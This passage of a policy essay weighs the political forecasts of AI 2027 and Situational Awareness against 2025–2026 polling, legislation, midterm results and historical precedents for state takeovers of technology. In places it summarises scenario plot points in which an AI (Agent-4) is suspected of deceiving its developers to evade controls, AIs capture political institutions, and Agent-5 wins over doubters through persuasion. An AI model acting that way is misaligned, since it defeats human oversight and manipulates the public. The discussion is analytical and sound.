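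The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave little sign that voters were moving in that direction without such a shock. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important problem and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*. If each voter chose one problem, about three in ten chose something else, which could be health care, immigration, the war or AI.

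### From backlash to contentment

Public opinion reverses quickly in the race ending of *AI 2027*. In November 2027, China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development, and most of the American public supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while winning, and he continues development. The story gives no reason for the public's view. Fear of AI would explain it, and would fit the 64 percent who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. However, the poll question didn't mention China, and some people who want a slower pace might change their minds if they thought a rival would keep going.

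In AI 2027, the anger of the voters who were ignored in November fades. The holiday season brings "incredible optimism", with a soaring economy, friendlier politics and impressive new apps. By mid-2028 Agent-5, the superintelligent successor to the AI in the leaked memo, is available to everyone. People are losing their jobs, but copies of Agent-5 inside the government manage the change so well that people are "happy to be replaced". Politicians who take its advice are generous to those who lose out. Earlier warnings about bioweapons and market crashes haven't come true, so people who still give them are laughed at. Agent-5 is lovable and wise, and many of the remaining doubters soften after long conversations with it.

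AI 2027 offers no survey or historical case for this change in public opinion. In its discussion of persuasion, it deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything, and argues that the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is a sensible defence of how Agent-5 wins over officials, who already wanted to believe in it. It is a much weaker explanation of the shift among the 60 percent of the public who disapproved of OpenBrain in July, because lobbyists rarely make people love an unpopular company.

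AI 2027's prediction that the backlash fades by December 2027 is easier to believe. Immigration fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in Gallup's poll between February and May 2026, so an issue can lose more than half its salience in three months. Most of the scenario's job losses also come after December 2027. People could talk less about AI even if they like it no more than before.

Public opinion would probably take longer to recover than to sour, judging by how Americans have rated their economy. In February 2009, 69 percent told Gallup that economic conditions were poor. The share who thought things were getting better then rose from 11 to 34 percent in two months, but half the country still called conditions poor in April 2011, and a third did in April 2013. Ratings fell much faster in 2020, when the share who called conditions excellent or good dropped from 63 to 27 percent between February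 and April. The comparison is imperfect because the economy recovered slowly after 2009, while the economy in AI 2027 grows faster than any in history. Even so, for the public to be happy by mid-2028, opinion would have to improve much faster than it did after 2009.

Personal benefits might speed up the shift in opinion. In the October 2026 poll that The Pulse of NH reported, 50 percent of Americans said AI was good for them personally, eight points more than said it was good for society. But this finding can also count against the scenario, because most Americans still thought AI was bad for society even though half said it was good for them. Agent-5 would, however, offer them far more than a chatbot does, including an income without work.

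Money would address only some of the objections, though. In the same poll, 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. An AI that manages the whole economic transition, advises every politician and persuades the doubters would give these respondents more reason to worry, even if it did the job well. In *AI 2027*, some people remain scared or unhappy in 2029, but by then the AIs have captured the political institutions so thoroughly that these people can do little except "post angry screeds into the void".

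## Why do legislatures barely slow AI in these stories?

Congress does almost nothing in *AI 2027* before October 2027, and it passes no law restraining OpenBrain before the story splits. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland give this explanation for why Congress and the courts can't stop the company: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." They support it with no source or historical case.

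The first attempt at regulation in *AI 2027* comes in July 2027, when rival companies that can no longer compete with OpenBrain push for immediate rules to slow it down. They are too late because OpenBrain already has the president's support. After the October leak, Congress subpoenas officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority.

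Courts matter in the story mainly as an obstacle to the government. Seizing the rivals' data centres would be a "political and legal nightmare" if their chief executives resisted, and in the slowdown ending the executives agree not to sue. The story mentions state legislatures only in the footnote about Congress, which lists "preempting state legislation" (overriding state laws with federal ones) among the favours the White House could do for OpenBrain. It doesn't mention the November 2026 midterm elections.

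Part of the footnote's answer is that Congress is out of the loop, and the story gives a reason for this. The 50 officials who know about Agent-2 come from the White House, the defence and energy departments, and the federal AI safety and cybersecurity agencies, so none of them works for Congress. Real legislators in 2026 were trying to keep up. According to Rep. Min's office, a House subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, where members asked about fake pornography, energy use and AI systems that might refuse military orders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus that plans to investigate AI failures quickly through contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. The caucus would still depend on what those contacts are willing to disclose.

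In *Situational Awareness*, Congress mostly pays for AI development. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to have a role because the project will cost trillions and needs checks and balances, and he suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. He notes that Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project and says this "probably" shouldn't happen again. He thinks regulation might suit slower AI development, but not a situation that changes every week. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Congress had not appropriated the trillions by 21 May 2026, but calls his verdict provisional because some of the deadlines fall in 2027 or later.

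### How fast can Congress act?

In the race ending, Congress has about 60 days between the leak in October and superintelligence in December. To influence the committee vote on slowing down, also in October, it would have to pass a law in under a month, as it has sometimes done.

| Law | Counted from | Days to signature | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act, 2020 | Covid emergency declaration | 14 | About $2 trillion in relief |
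| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, 2008 | Collapse of Lehman Brothers | 18 | $700 billion to rescue banks |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | 11 September attacks | 45 | Wider surveillance powers |
| Kefauver–Harris Amendment, 1962 | Newspaper report on thalidomide | 87 | Drug makers must prove their drugs work |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act, 2002 | Enron's bankruptcy | 240 | Stricter rules on company accounts |
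| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Bombing of Hiroshima | 360 | Civilian control of nuclear technology |
| Dodd–Frank Act, 2010 | Collapse of Lehman Brothers | 674 | Stricter rules for banks |

The three laws that took less than 60 days mainly gave the executive branch money or power. Laws that restrained an industry, or put a technology under a new authority, took between three months and almost two years. The sample is small and hand-picked, and it leaves out shocks after which Congress passed nothing.

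On this evidence, *AI 2027* is right that Congress probably wouldn't restrain OpenBrain by December. It is stranger that Congress also doesn't pass the kind of law it can pass quickly, such as emergency funding or new presidential powers. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, Congress does pass such a law, similar to the Covid spending.

The 1962 drug law is the closest match to the leak. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that a federal drug reviewer had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Congress could respond within three months partly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill.

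If Congress took 87 days after a leak in mid-October 2027, it would pass the law around 10 January, a few weeks after superintelligence. But if AI progressed at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, as Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated for 2025, the 60 days between the leak and superintelligence would stretch to about 92, and the law would pass just in time. So if a bill were ready, a difference of a few weeks would determine whether Congress was too slow. A leak in October would also come shortly before Congress usually passes its annual defence bill, to which members often attach unrelated measures.

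*AI 2027* also doesn't explain why lawmakers wait for the leak. OpenBrain announces in July that it has achieved AGI, and the public already dislikes the company. Counting from July, Congress has five months, which would be enough time if it moved as fast as it did on the 1962 law, but not if it took as long as it did on Sarbanes–Oxley.

A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia in late 2026 unfolded much as one does in *AI 2027*, where a newspaper story quickly produces demands for testimony but no immediate law. The *New York Times* reported on 29 October that American officials had linked a close contact of Nvidia's chief executive to Chinese intelligence. Lau and colleagues write that a Senate committee scheduled a hearing for 3 December, five weeks after the report. By 1 December, the House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the defence bill, but Congress had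 not yet passed them. However, these measures were aimed at China, and a law restraining America's own leading company would probably meet more resistance.

### The laws of 2025 and 2026

States acted before Congress. In 2025 they considered 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to a trade-group count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only a few of these laws deal with frontier AI, the most advanced models.

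California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025, about nine months after it was introduced, and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

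New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published safety plans, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Two other Californian bills from 2025 concerned independent checks on AI. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to join a public register before carrying out certain audits from 2027.

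The European Union has the strongest powers of these governments. Its AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal from the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce these rules.

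These laws could delay a product or force a company to disclose a danger, but none caps computing power or makes a company ask permission before training a larger model.

The White House has tried to weaken state laws, as the footnote in *AI 2027* suggests it could, but Congress hasn't gone along so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding.

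The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither is a statute.

Political pressure has done more than legislation to stop or weaken state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts how a Utah bill on frontier AI passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Colorado faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, and replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. *AI 2027* was therefore right that a president could help an AI company at the state level, although the president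 has mostly done so by discouraging laws rather than overriding them.

Congress's attempts to preempt state AI laws have also become milder. A bipartisan House draft from June would preempt them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the failed bill, later objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws survive.

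The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A more drastic bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Members of Congress were proposing to stop AI 13 months before *AI 2027* has many of them call it their top priority. The bills didn't move quickly. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the September recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

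### The midterm elections

In *AI 2027*, the opposition party is more eager than the governing party to stop AI. The real opposition, the Democrats, won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In 2027 they will control the committees that issue subpoenas. Democratic Senator Ed Markey joked that Congress would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

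Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even united Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The footnote's "too divided" therefore seems justified for any law the president opposes.

Polls disagree about how much AI affected the election result. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a "major" factor. But when the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan measured what drove people's votes, AI came last, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). As with the war in Iran, the wording of the question probably explains the gap, because NBC asked about AI on its own. Even in Buchanan's poll, respondents put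 AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

Data centres gave voters a way to act without Congress. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and voters sided against the industry on 40. Some measures were bans or moratoriums, and others were only advisory. Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030, so a halt there could matter. But developers might build elsewhere, and some analysts expect tighter rules rather than broad bans. Local limits would do little to stop OpenBrain in late 2027 unless they started early enough to reduce the computing power it has by then.

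The AI industry and its critics both spent heavily on the 2026 election. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, received money from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, got half its donations from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

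NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent over $63 million and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Leading the Future's higher win rate is hard to interpret because many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI.

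In the contested races, which are more informative, money helped defeat a candidate but didn't reliably secure the policies donors wanted. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary despite $15 million in support from Public First. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* also reports that Leading the Future and Public First largely withdrew from general-election races.

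The industry also has an easier task in Congress than its critics, because it can block a law with just 41 senators or a presidential veto, while they need both chambers and the president to pass one. Campaign money could therefore help keep Congress inactive even if most voters want regulation. *AI 2027* never mentions campaign spending before its branch point, although mentioning it would strengthen the claim that Congress can't act.

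### Theories of policy change

Political scientists have several theories of when governments respond to public concern. A scenario writer could use them to work out how a legislature would behave instead of guessing.

In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". A problem exists for some time before a dramatic event alarms the public, which demands a solution. People then learn what the solution would cost, get bored or discouraged, and turn to something else. Any law has to pass while interest is high, though an agency created then may survive long afterwards. In *AI 2027*, the October leak would be the moment of alarm, and Congress would have a limited time to act. The theory would also explain why the anger fades, although Downs's public loses interest partly because reform is expensive, while OpenBrain's critics start to enjoy the benefits of AI.

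Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed the theory of "punctuated equilibrium" in 1993. They argued that a small group of officials, companies and experts usually controls a policy area, and little changes. When the public begins to see the issue differently, or opponents take it to another institution, many people get involved at once and policy can change abruptly. A writer using this theory would work out who controls AI policy and what could end their control. Aschenbrenner's account of a government that reacts "slowly at first, then all at once" follows the same pattern, but he doesn't cite the theory. In *AI 2027*, policy also changes abruptly after the leak, but the White House makes the new policy and Congress only investigates.

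Christopher Wlezien's 1995 "thermostatic" theory is the easiest to put into a model. Let *P\** be the amount of regulation the public wants, *P* the amount it thinks exists, and *R* its demand for more, so that *R* = *P\** − *P*. As AI becomes more frightening, *P\** rises, and demand grows until politicians act. Once they do, *P* rises and demand falls, even if people are just as afraid of AI as before.

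The thermostatic model of public opinion explains the fading backlash better than *AI 2027* does. In October, the White House tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control and that the government has now established oversight. If people believed this, they would demand less regulation, and Congress would face less pressure to pass a law. This explanation requires the public to notice the policy, which is fairly likely because the oversight committee is widely announced.

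*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* don't explicitly use any of these theories. *Plan A* does include a fictional act of Congress, the AI Transparency Act of 2027. The theories couldn't have predicted how many days Congress needs to respond, but using them would have required the scenarios to explain why pressure on Congress rises and falls.

### Would these laws stop Agent-4?

*AI 2027* leaves out California's and New York's AI laws because it was published before they were enacted. California's SB 53 would change one part of the plot. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenBrain's safety team suspects Agent-4 of something very similar in September 2027. As a San Francisco company, OpenBrain might then have to tell California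 officials before anyone leaked the memo to a newspaper, unless Congress had overridden the law by then.

The best defence of the scenario is that this would make little difference. OpenBrain could argue that its evidence was circumstantial and that it had no incident to report. If it did report one, it would have 15 days to do so. Agent-4 produces a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so the company could make another two years' worth in that time. A $1 million fine equals about 15 minutes of OpenBrain's 2026 revenue of $35 billion. At that revenue, the EU could fine it about $1 billion, but the EU's rules apply mainly to models on its market, and OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only internally.

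A federal law could be stronger. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would cover Agent-4 even though OpenBrain uses it only internally, and a suspension could take effect immediately. But the order would have to come from the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will. In *AI 2027* the president's representatives already sit on the committee that can stop Agent-4, so the new power would still depend on an administration that is afraid of losing to China. The Sanders–Casar bill would leave the president less choice because the pause would be written into the statute, but Congress would probably have to override his veto to pass it.

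## How strong is Aschenbrenner's case that the state will run the AGI project?

If Congress is too slow to restrain an AI company, the executive branch could take charge of it instead. Aschenbrenner expects roughly this in *The Project*, the chapter on government in Situational Awareness, although his officials want to beat China rather than calm frightened voters. His argument has about six steps:

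1. Superintelligence will give whichever country has it first a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete, by building more power plants and data centres than the United States and by stealing American algorithms and models.
3. Private companies can't protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and they are unfit to command it or to manage its dangers while competing with each other.
4. Regulation and treaties can't solve these problems in time.
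5. American officials will realise all this late, after some frightening demonstrations of AI, and will then act very fast.
6. By 2027 or 2028, therefore, the leading labs will merge, nominally by choice, into a project under government direction.

Aschenbrenner defends the claim about military advantage in section IIId of *Situational Awareness*, "The Free World Must Prevail", mainly with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. But the coalition had spent years manufacturing its better weapons, and a superintelligence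 would also need factories to produce its own. This objection hardly affects the forecast, because officials only have to believe in the advantage to act on it.

Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty in the same chapter. He argues that any government that takes AI seriously enough to sign one will also see that a lag of months could become permanent, so each side would have a strong reason to cheat. *Plan A*, by contrast, depends on a treaty being workable.

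### Prediction and advocacy

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner often mixes forecast with advocacy. One paragraph of Situational Awareness contains "we will need" six times, each time about the government. Elsewhere he writes that the AGI project "will need to be, will be, integrally a defense project", which turns a need into a prediction.

The argument from national security works only if governments reliably do what security requires, and Aschenbrenner doesn't think they do. He calls Washington "infamously dysfunctional", expects a late and clumsy response, and isn't confident that a government project would be competent. His forecast therefore depends on officials coming to see AI as he does and responding by taking charge. He supports this claim with historical precedents and an argument from incentives.

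In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview from June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel objected that a president with superintelligence could be as dangerous as a chief executive with it. He also called nationalisation irreversible and asked why the country shouldn't wait for more evidence. Aschenbrenner answered that American checks and balances have lasted over 200 years, while those of AI labs failed their first test. (He was probably thinking of OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.) Patel's objections are good reasons not to want a state-run project, but they barely affect the forecast that there will be one, because governments often do unwise things.

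### What form would the project take?

Aschenbrenner expects cloud companies, AI labs and the government to form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts. He allows that the project might involve "literal nationalization" but doesn't think it has to. The labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge, much as they "voluntarily" made commitments to the White House in 2023 (the quotation marks are his).

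In Aschenbrenner's version of a state-run project, shareholders could keep ownership of the companies, but the government would hold final command, vet the researchers and reserve military uses for itself. Under nationalisation, by contrast, the state would own the companies or their assets. His model is Boeing, which built the B-29 and later bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. The AI companies would similarly sell civilian superintelligence once the danger had passed. He notes that even this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one.

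Aschenbrenner was less specific in his interview with Patel, where he said government involvement could mean nationalisation, a public-private partnership, a relationship like that with a defence contractor, or a government project that absorbs the labs' staff. Patel preferred a lighter arrangement, in which several companies keep competing but talk to the president's national security adviser before a big training run. Aschenbrenner asked in response whether Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would then be the one launching cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

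If all of these arrangements count, the forecast is almost certain to come true, because a government will involve itself in a technology that can hack its enemies. The merger is much less certain, and it is the one that would end competition between American labs.

### The precedents

Aschenbrenner compares the government response he expects to the Manhattan Project, the Second World War and Covid. The table also includes the US government's takeover of radio in 1917, which he doesn't mention.

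| Case | What prompted action | How long it took | Who had the technology before | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1917 | Entry into the First World War | About a day | Mostly private companies | Took over the stations and returned them by 1920 |
| Atomic bomb, 1939–41 | Fear of a German bomb | 28 months from Einstein's letter to a full-scale effort | Nobody | Built and owned the bombs |
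| War production, 1941–42 | Pearl Harbor | Two months to end civilian car production | Private manufacturers | Placed huge orders and paid for many new factories |
| Covid vaccines, 2020 | The pandemic | Nine weeks from the emergency declaration to the vaccine programme | Mostly private companies | Funded development and bought doses in advance |

The Manhattan Project is Aschenbrenner's main comparison, but it is a poor match on ownership. In 1939 no company had a bomb, so the government had no labs to merge and no shareholders to compensate. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" because the government started and oversaw the whole bomb effort. Dubach adds that states could control uranium-235 and plutonium, whereas anyone who steals an AI model can copy it without limit. This makes tight security more valuable for AI but also less likely to work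 for long.

The bomb project also started slowly. As Situational Awareness recounts, Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. We can't tell from this precedent which event to count the 28 months from. If Aschenbrenner's essay was the equivalent of Einstein's letter, they ran out in October 2026, with no merger. If we count from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, they end in November 2028, just inside his window.

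The Second World War and Covid are better evidence that the American government can act within weeks, but in both cases it left most of the technology in private hands. General Motors remained a private company while it made weapons, and Pfizer and BioNTech kept their vaccine. Aschenbrenner bases his forecast of speed on these two cases and his forecast of central control on the Manhattan Project, but in none of the three did the government quickly take over technology that private companies already had.

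Radio is the best precedent for Aschenbrenner's case, because the US Navy took over private stations as soon as the country entered the First World War. The navy wanted to keep control after the war, but Congress didn't agree and the stations went back to their owners. However, that takeover followed a declaration of war, and Aschenbrenner expects a state-run AGI project even without one.

Other technologies became essential to the military without any such takeover. Weapons factories depend on electricity, but the US government never moved the country's electrical engineers to a secret site. Britain and France did nationalise their power companies in the 1940s, but mainly for economic reasons. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and in the early 1960s the government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms made. The chipmakers stayed private and soon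 sold most of their output to civilians. The Defense Department funded the internet's predecessor from 1969, but by 1995 private companies had taken over the main network, the reverse of the shift Aschenbrenner forecasts for AGI.

These examples are too few and too hand-picked to give a base rate. But they show that military importance isn't enough to cause a takeover, and that the bomb is an unusual case to reason from. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

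### The idea in Washington

The comparison with the Manhattan Project caught on in Washington anyway. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on it to reach AGI. The commission wanted the executive branch to have money and authority for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so it seems to have intended the government to hire these companies rather than own them.

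*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) is the most detailed study of how the state could run an AGI project. Harris and Harris spent a year on it for their firm, Gladstone AI, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, lab researchers and constitutional lawyers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that American data centres depend on Chinese components that could be compromised. They want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group controls superintelligence. They leave open whether the government should nationalise the labs or work with them through contracts.

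Harris and Harris agree with Aschenbrenner that officials will suddenly recognise the need for a government project. Their agreement only weakly confirms his forecast, since they draw on his essay and on insiders at the same labs.

The Trump administration adopted the Manhattan Project comparison in November 2025 in an executive order, the Genesis Mission, that put the Energy Department's laboratories to work on AI for science, according to Dubach. The historian Adam Tooze finds the comparison unhelpful in his column *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project"). He points out that the leading figures in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, not scientists, soldiers or officials. The original project also opened an era of government-funded research at big universities, a system that he says the Trump administration strongly opposes.

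Aschenbrenner also expects far larger sums, with Congress spending trillions of dollars. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), AI developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the Genesis Mission, which is about a quarter of 1 percent of one trillion dollars. That support also goes the other way, from the companies to a government programme.

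### Is a takeover inevitable?

Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable, but a government can usually get the military benefits of a technology by buying it and guarding only the last, secret steps. Electricity is an example, since someone who steals a generator still can't build a stealth bomber. If AI is a similar input, which each user combines with their own data and tools, the Pentagon could rent the same models as everyone else and keep its own applications classified. It has already started to do this. Dubach reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million defence contract and that its Claude was the first model the government cleared for classified networks.

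The best reply is that a superintelligent model would be much closer to a finished weapon than a generator is. A spy who copied it would have an automated researcher that could also design the secret last steps. Training it would take an enormous cluster that only two or three companies could afford, so the government would have a few obvious places to control. This is a strong argument for military-grade security at those companies but a weaker one for merging them, because the government could guard each one separately, as it does with rival defence contractors.

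Aschenbrenner's forecast might also discourage the investment it depends on. In his scenario, private investors fund the giant clusters that lead to AGI. Leicht, in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, asks why anyone would pay to build AGI if the government will take it away once they succeed.

How much the prospect of a takeover would deter investors depends on what they would get back. If they put the probability of a takeover at *p* and would keep a share *c* of the value after one, they expect to keep 1 − *p*(1 − *c*) of the total. With *p* at 50 percent and *c* at 40 percent, that is 70 percent, which would still justify a very large investment if AGI is worth what its builders hope. The joint venture that Aschenbrenner describes would presumably leave investors with something, and the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property.

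The prospect of a government takeover doesn't seem to have deterred investors so far. The Stargate plan alone proposes spending $500 billion over four years on computing for OpenAI. This is most likely because investors don't expect a takeover. If so, Leicht's objection doesn't rule out the build-up, but many investors disagree with Aschenbrenner's forecast. Dubach reads Aschenbrenner's own investment fund as a hedge, a way to profit from AI before the state takes over.

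Timing is a bigger problem. Leicht notes that Aschenbrenner expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence and describes early AGI as fairly easy to control. Early AGI may therefore not frighten anyone enough to prompt a merger, and a few months later it would be too late to organise one. Aschenbrenner can reply that weaker systems will cause enough alarm first, by hacking critical systems or helping novices make bioweapons. The attack on Hugging Face supports this reply, since it came before anyone had superintelligence.

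But the project could still be slow even if the government decided quickly. Harris and Harris estimate that many of the necessary security measures would take months to years, and moving the supply chain out of China would take years. Congress could approve the money in two weeks, as it did for Covid, and the government would still be running a lab that China could steal from. Aschenbrenner accepts that an earlier start would be better, but his precedents give no reason to expect one.

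AI companies could also give the government less warning. Leicht suggests that if their leaders expected a takeover, they might understate what their models can do, or save up computing power and skip a generation of models so that nobody sees the intermediate steps. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". But hiding that much would require hundreds of employees to stay silent, and several have already gone to the press or to investigators.

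In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) called Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 too optimistic and warned that leaders who believed in a false deadline could justify almost anything, including nationalising the labs. His technical case has held up poorly, since he argued that language models can't reason a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. His warning is still useful because officials could start the project if they wrongly thought superintelligence was a year away.

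### The missing public

Aschenbrenner's best defence for leaving voters out of his argument is that the Manhattan Project needed no public support, because hardly anyone knew about it. But secrecy would be much harder for an AGI project than it was for a wartime weapon, because millions of people use AI products and Congress has to approve the spending in public.

By late 2026, people were demanding state action for reasons quite different from Aschenbrenner's. Ackerman (2026), writing from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, but he wants to take it away from "oligarchs" to protect people's jobs, freedom and lives. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. On the right, Townhall cites a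 September poll in which most respondents, Trump voters included, favoured an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence.

This pressure could lead the state to take over the labs sooner than national security concerns would. But a government that took over because voters feared the labs would probably slow development, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the state to build AGI as fast as possible. A president who tried to speed up development with public money would have to explain to those voters why they were paying for it.

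### How the forecast has done so far

Reviewers have been kinder to the essay's technical predictions than to its political ones. *Retrospective Book Review*, a newsletter post from autumn 2025, reports on a group of friends who spent two and a half months reading and assessing the essays. The reviewer thought Aschenbrenner didn't look "particularly wrong" on the predictions that extrapolate trends. That verdict doesn't cover the merger, because the predictions the reviewer picks out from *The Project* concern AI revenue, company valuations and automated workers. The reviewer also objects to the chapter's framing, arguing that racing China makes it harder to keep control of AI and that it hardly matters who wins if control fails.

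Dubach checks Aschenbrenner's political predictions as well as his technical ones. He finds that by 21 May 2026, most of the technical predictions he examined had come true or were on course. For example, Aschenbrenner had expected AI to master a difficult science test within one or two generations of models, and the best score rose from 60 to 94 percent. But the labs had not merged, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a state AGI project.

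Aschenbrenner wanted to keep the computing clusters in the United States and asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" American export policy moved in the opposite direction. The Trump administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced AI chips to companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In December 2025 it also announced that Nvidia could sell powerful chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires officials to come to believe that superintelligence will decide the balance of power. Officials who believed this would be unlikely to sell their chief rival the chips needed to build it, which suggests that the administration did not yet believe it.

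Dubach explains the split record by arguing that computing power and energy use follow fairly regular trends, unlike elections and changes of leadership. That is plausible, although he concedes that a reader of industry research could have worked out most of the technical predictions. The political ones were harder, and Aschenbrenner's prediction of a state-run AGI project could still come true by 2028.

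In the White House accord of September 2026, AI developers agreed to put outside evaluators inside their labs. The labs remain separate, private and in competition, and a government can inspect companies for decades without running them. A generous grader could still call the accord the start of heavy government involvement, so the verdict on Aschenbrenner's prediction will depend heavily on definitions.

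## Why does the government take only partial control in AI 2027?

Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to merge into one state-run project, but for most of *AI 2027* the American government takes much less control. By October 2027 it has seats on the committee that runs OpenBrain, but it doesn't own the company and has given up on replacing its chief executive. The president could have nationalised OpenBrain in February, eight months before the leak, but decided against it.

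### From a contract to a committee

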